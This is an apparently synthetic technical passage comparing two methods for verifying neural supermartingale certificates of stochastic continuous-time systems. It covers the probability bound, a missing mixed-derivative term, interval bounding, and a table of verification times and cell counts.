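*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) verifies neural certificates for such systems. In the simplest version, the certificate V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe ones. Its average rate of change must be negative until the system reaches its goal. Because V starts at no more than 1 and does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. If β = 20, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%.

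Their general formula includes only the second derivative in each variable separately. This is correct for their two test systems, where each noise source affects only one variable. If the same noise affects two variables, the formula also needs the mixed derivatives. For dX₁ = dX₂ = dB and V = (x₁ + x₂)², the average rate of change of V is 4, but the formula without mixed derivatives gives 2. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses the full formula.

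Both groups write the average rate as a computation graph and bound it with intervals. The networks need smooth activations, since V must have continuous second derivatives. Neustroev and colleagues found the bounds on the rate much looser than those on V, and often had to split cells. They also penalise large weights during training to keep the bounds tight.

Kong and colleagues train on the bounds themselves, so a training loss of zero proves the certificate. The table compares the methods for a guaranteed probability of 95%. The last four systems are versions of geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise grows with the state.

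| System | Neustroev et al., time | Cells | Kong et al., time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 states | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Brownian, 2 states | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
| Brownian, 3 states | out of memory | 434,186 | 640 s | 7,319 |
| Brownian, 4 states | not run | – | 4,241 s | 61,228 |
| Brownian, 5 states | not run | – | 114,282 s | 342,208 |

Going from four to five state variables multiplied the time by 27, to almost 32 hours. Linear bounds on second derivatives, like those in ∂-CROWN, might reduce the number of cells, but neither group tried them.

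For a system with ten state variables, Kong and colleagues replaced the cells with 100,000 random samples and needed less than ten seconds. With very high confidence, the conditions fail on at most 0.13% of the state space. The guaranteed probability applies only if they hold everywhere, which the samples cannot prove.
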